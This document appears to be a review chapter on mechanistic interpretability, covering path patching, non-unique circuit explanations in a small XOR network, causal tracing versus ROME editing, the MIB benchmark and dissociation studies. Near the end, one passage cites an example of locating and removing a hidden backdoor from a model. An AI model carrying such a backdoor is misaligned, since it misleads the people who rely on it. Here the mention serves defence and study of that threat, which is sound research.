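Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test an existing explanation of how transformers repeat text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the language model GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high confidence. On the simplest account, one head records at each token which token came before it. A later "induction head" then finds the token that followed the earlier "N", which is "athan", and copies it. This account describes what the heads compute, but it also implies which paths they need. In a small two-layer transformer, those paths accounted for only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on prediction error. Adding paths through all the first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised the figure to 48.6 per cent.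 Path patching therefore showed that the simplest account was incomplete, although it could not reveal what the heads compute.

### Where-then-what and what-then-where

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two orders in which researchers work. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network's activations for places that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values. Concept Relevance Propagation is where-then-what, since it scores channels before anyone interprets them. TCAV is closer to what-then-where, since it starts from a chosen concept.

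The two orders have different standards of success. A circuit succeeds if it gives the same answers as the whole network when run on its own, while a proposed algorithm succeeds if it predicts the results of interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher takes a variable's value from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another, both in the algorithm and at the matching place in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

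### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether either order leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other order, starting with only two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect mappings from the algorithms' gates to groups of neurons, including at least one for each algorithm.

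An even smaller, made-up network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs are *A* and *B*, its hidden neurons are *h*₁ = *A* + *B* and *h*₂ = max(0, *A* + *B* − 0.5), and its output is 3*h*₁ − 4*h*₂.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR means "OR but not AND". One researcher could say that *h*₁ computes OR, because it is above 0.5 whenever at least one input is 1, and that *h*₂ computes AND, because it is above 1 only when both inputs are 1. Another could choose different thresholds and say that *h*₁ computes AND, because it is above 1.5 only when both inputs are 1, and that *h*₂ computes OR, because it is above 0.25 whenever at least one input is 1. Both interpretations fit every input.

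An interchange intervention can test whether *h*₁ computes OR or AND. Suppose one input is 0 and the other is 1, and the researcher sets *h*₁ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, the answer is still 1. This is the expected result if *h*₁ computes OR, because OR is 1 both before and after the swap. If *h*₁ computed AND, the swap should have changed the answer to 0.

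Interventions therefore narrow the choice, but in the XOR experiment they did not narrow it to one, because all 159 mappings had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Some of these mappings may be duplicates in effect. If a neuron in the next layer only passes on the value of *h*₁, a researcher could locate OR in either neuron and describe the same path through the network. The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal either, so some may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But such duplicates don't explain how two different algorithms could both have perfect accuracy.

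"Where" and "what" are separate questions here, and neither has a unique answer. More than one algorithm was consistent with the same circuit, and the same algorithm could be mapped to more than one place in the network.

### Toy networks and the pragmatic reply

A six-neuron network that computes XOR is very different from a language model, and the evidence on how the number of explanations changes with size is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the where-then-what search and from 8 to 3,700 in the what-then-where search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger than these networks but also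 do far more, so these trends don't show how many explanations to expect for them.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject an alternative just because it needs one more neuron.

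A pragmatist can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is good when rival explanations predict the same result for anything a user might do to the network, but weaker when they predict different results for an intervention, as the two interpretations of *h*₁ do. Someone who removed *h*₁ to disable AND would disable OR instead.

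### Locating a fact and editing it

If localization were a reliable guide to control, it should at least show where to change a network. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores information instead of corrupting it. In one of their examples, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then puts the original activations back a few layers at a time and records how much of the probability returns:

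tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noisy) / (*p* original − *p* noisy).

If restoring some layers brought the probability up to 0.4, their tracing effect would be about 0.43.

To edit facts, Hase and colleagues used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's designers had chosen which layer to edit from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

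Those last figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, with average scores above 96 per cent, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. But the conclusion also rests on broader tests, in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The largest gains came when the editing task used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

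Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing shows where a change can override it. Information builds up over many layers, so a change in one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. Even "where in the network" therefore has more than one meaning. The experiments covered only short factual sentences and two fairly small models.

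In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether successfully editing a model's behavior shows that the researcher has found where that behavior is located. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. When Wang and Veitch added such vectors to 16 random heads instead, it often had no noticeable effect, so the choice of heads seemed to matter.

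The difference largely disappeared once they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to random heads were then often as effective as edits to the chosen ones, and nearly as effective as retraining the whole model. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as retraining the whole model, though none of those heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

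This is one behaviour in one model, but it shows a general weakness of using edits as evidence. An optimised edit can insert activations that the head would never produce, so a successful edit shows that the head can influence truthfulness, not that the model normally uses it that way. Activation patching is less vulnerable to this problem because it inserts only values that the model produces on other inputs.

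### Scoring the two searches separately

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables, the intermediate values of a proposed algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call both tracks localization in *MIB*, but only the circuit track leaves out what the parts compute. The causal-variable track is what-then-where because it starts with an algorithm and then looks for where the network represents that algorithm's variables.

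On the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones, patching all the others with activations from a contrasting input. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is

*f* = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with everything patched) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything patched).

In the example with the keys, the full model has a preference of 4, and patching everything lowers it to −2. A circuit with a preference of 2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components favouring "is" might reach 5.5, for a faithfulness of 1.25. This circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which makes it a less accurate copy of the model. The benchmark therefore calculates two scores over a range of circuit sizes. One score rises with faithfulness,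 and the other measures the average distance of faithfulness from 1.

On the causal-variable track, the score is usually interchange intervention accuracy. For addition, the proposed algorithm is children's method of carrying a 1 when the units add up to 10 or more. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying the value stored there for 30 + 47 into the model's run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

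The best method overall on the circuit track was EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without testing them one by one. The best on the other track was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions in the activations to pass interchange interventions. These are their results for Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Task | Circuit: distance from full model (0 is best) | Random circuit | Variable sought | Accuracy in best layer (average layer) |
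|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 | The carried 1 | 65% (54%) |
| Multiple choice: colours | 0.14 | 0.74 | Position of the right answer | 91% (77%) |
| Multiple choice: easy science | 0.11 | 0.74 | Position of the right answer | 84% (74%) |

Arithmetic had the highest circuit score but the lowest accuracy for a variable, the carry. The comparison is imperfect because the circuit score averages addition and subtraction, while the carry variable applies only to addition. Still, it shows that researchers can find which connections matter for a task without being able to confirm what those connections compute. The accuracy may be low because the search missed the carry, or because the model adds without computing one.

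A faithful circuit isn't necessarily the right one. The benchmark includes a model trained to use a known circuit. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the connections, the best method scored 0.81 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71. Patching each connection exactly scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking (0.44), although it did very well on a GPT-2 task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching had too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

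Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons at capturing causal variables, even though they often come with readable names.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition later that year to improve on these results. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples. On the causal-variable track, a method that allowed curved as well as straight-line relationships raised average accuracy in finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. For the carried 1, it scored 53 per cent, against the original method's 54.

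Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including one that isn't in the model. In the extreme case, the search method computes the carry itself, and researchers wrongly attribute it to the model. A better score is therefore evidence about the model only if the same method fails when the variable is absent.

### Do grammar and reasoning use different circuits?

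Researchers can also use circuits to look for dissociations inside a language model. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network that handles grammar and word meaning but not reasoning or knowledge of the world, though others dispute this. Mahowald and colleagues call these abilities formal and functional linguistic competence, and suggest that language models might reason better if they kept the two apart. Hanna and colleagues tested whether models already do. In five language models, they found circuits for five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones.

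They compared the circuits in two ways. One was overlap, the proportion of components and connections that two circuits share. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as expected if formal and functional abilities are separate. But formal circuits also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single "grammar" region like the proposed language network.

The other comparison was cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another task when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. This measure did distinguish formal tasks from functional ones. Both formal and functional circuits performed better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

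This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but the test reverses a lesion study by keeping one part and disabling the rest. It shows what a circuit can do alone, not what the model would lose without it. As with lesions, the pattern could also arise from two circuits that each serve both abilities, but to different degrees.

The low overlap is also hard to interpret because, if many circuits can perform the same task, as in the XOR network, two searches may return different circuits even when the model has one mechanism. Overlap between circuits for different formal tasks is therefore informative only when compared with the overlap between circuits found independently for the same task. Cross-task faithfulness is better evidence that formal tasks have something in common, because it depends less on which of several equivalent circuits the search returns.

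### Localization as a starting point

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call localization "a useful starting point for mechanistic understanding, but not a self-contained analysis". Their main reason is that a model may represent and process the same information in many places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. They also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

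Researchers do not always take these limits into account. In the review's example of removing a hidden backdoor from a model, the researcher uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, although Hase and colleagues found that tracing was almost no help with that choice.

Barez and colleagues recommend moving from important layers to circuits to explain how a behaviour works. But most circuits consist of attention heads and whole layers, whose functions are seldom obvious. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that using smaller units doesn't solve the problem, because networks represent more features than they have neurons and a single neuron may contribute to several unrelated concepts.

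Circuit Tracer, a newer approach, is meant to answer both questions with one diagram. It replaces some of a model's layers with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, then traces how the features active on a given prompt influence one another. Each node in the diagram has a place in the network and, once a person or another model has labelled it, a description. However, the substitute only approximates the layers it replaces, so the diagram may omit part of the original computation or include steps that the model doesn't take. Researchers have to check for these errors by patching the original model.
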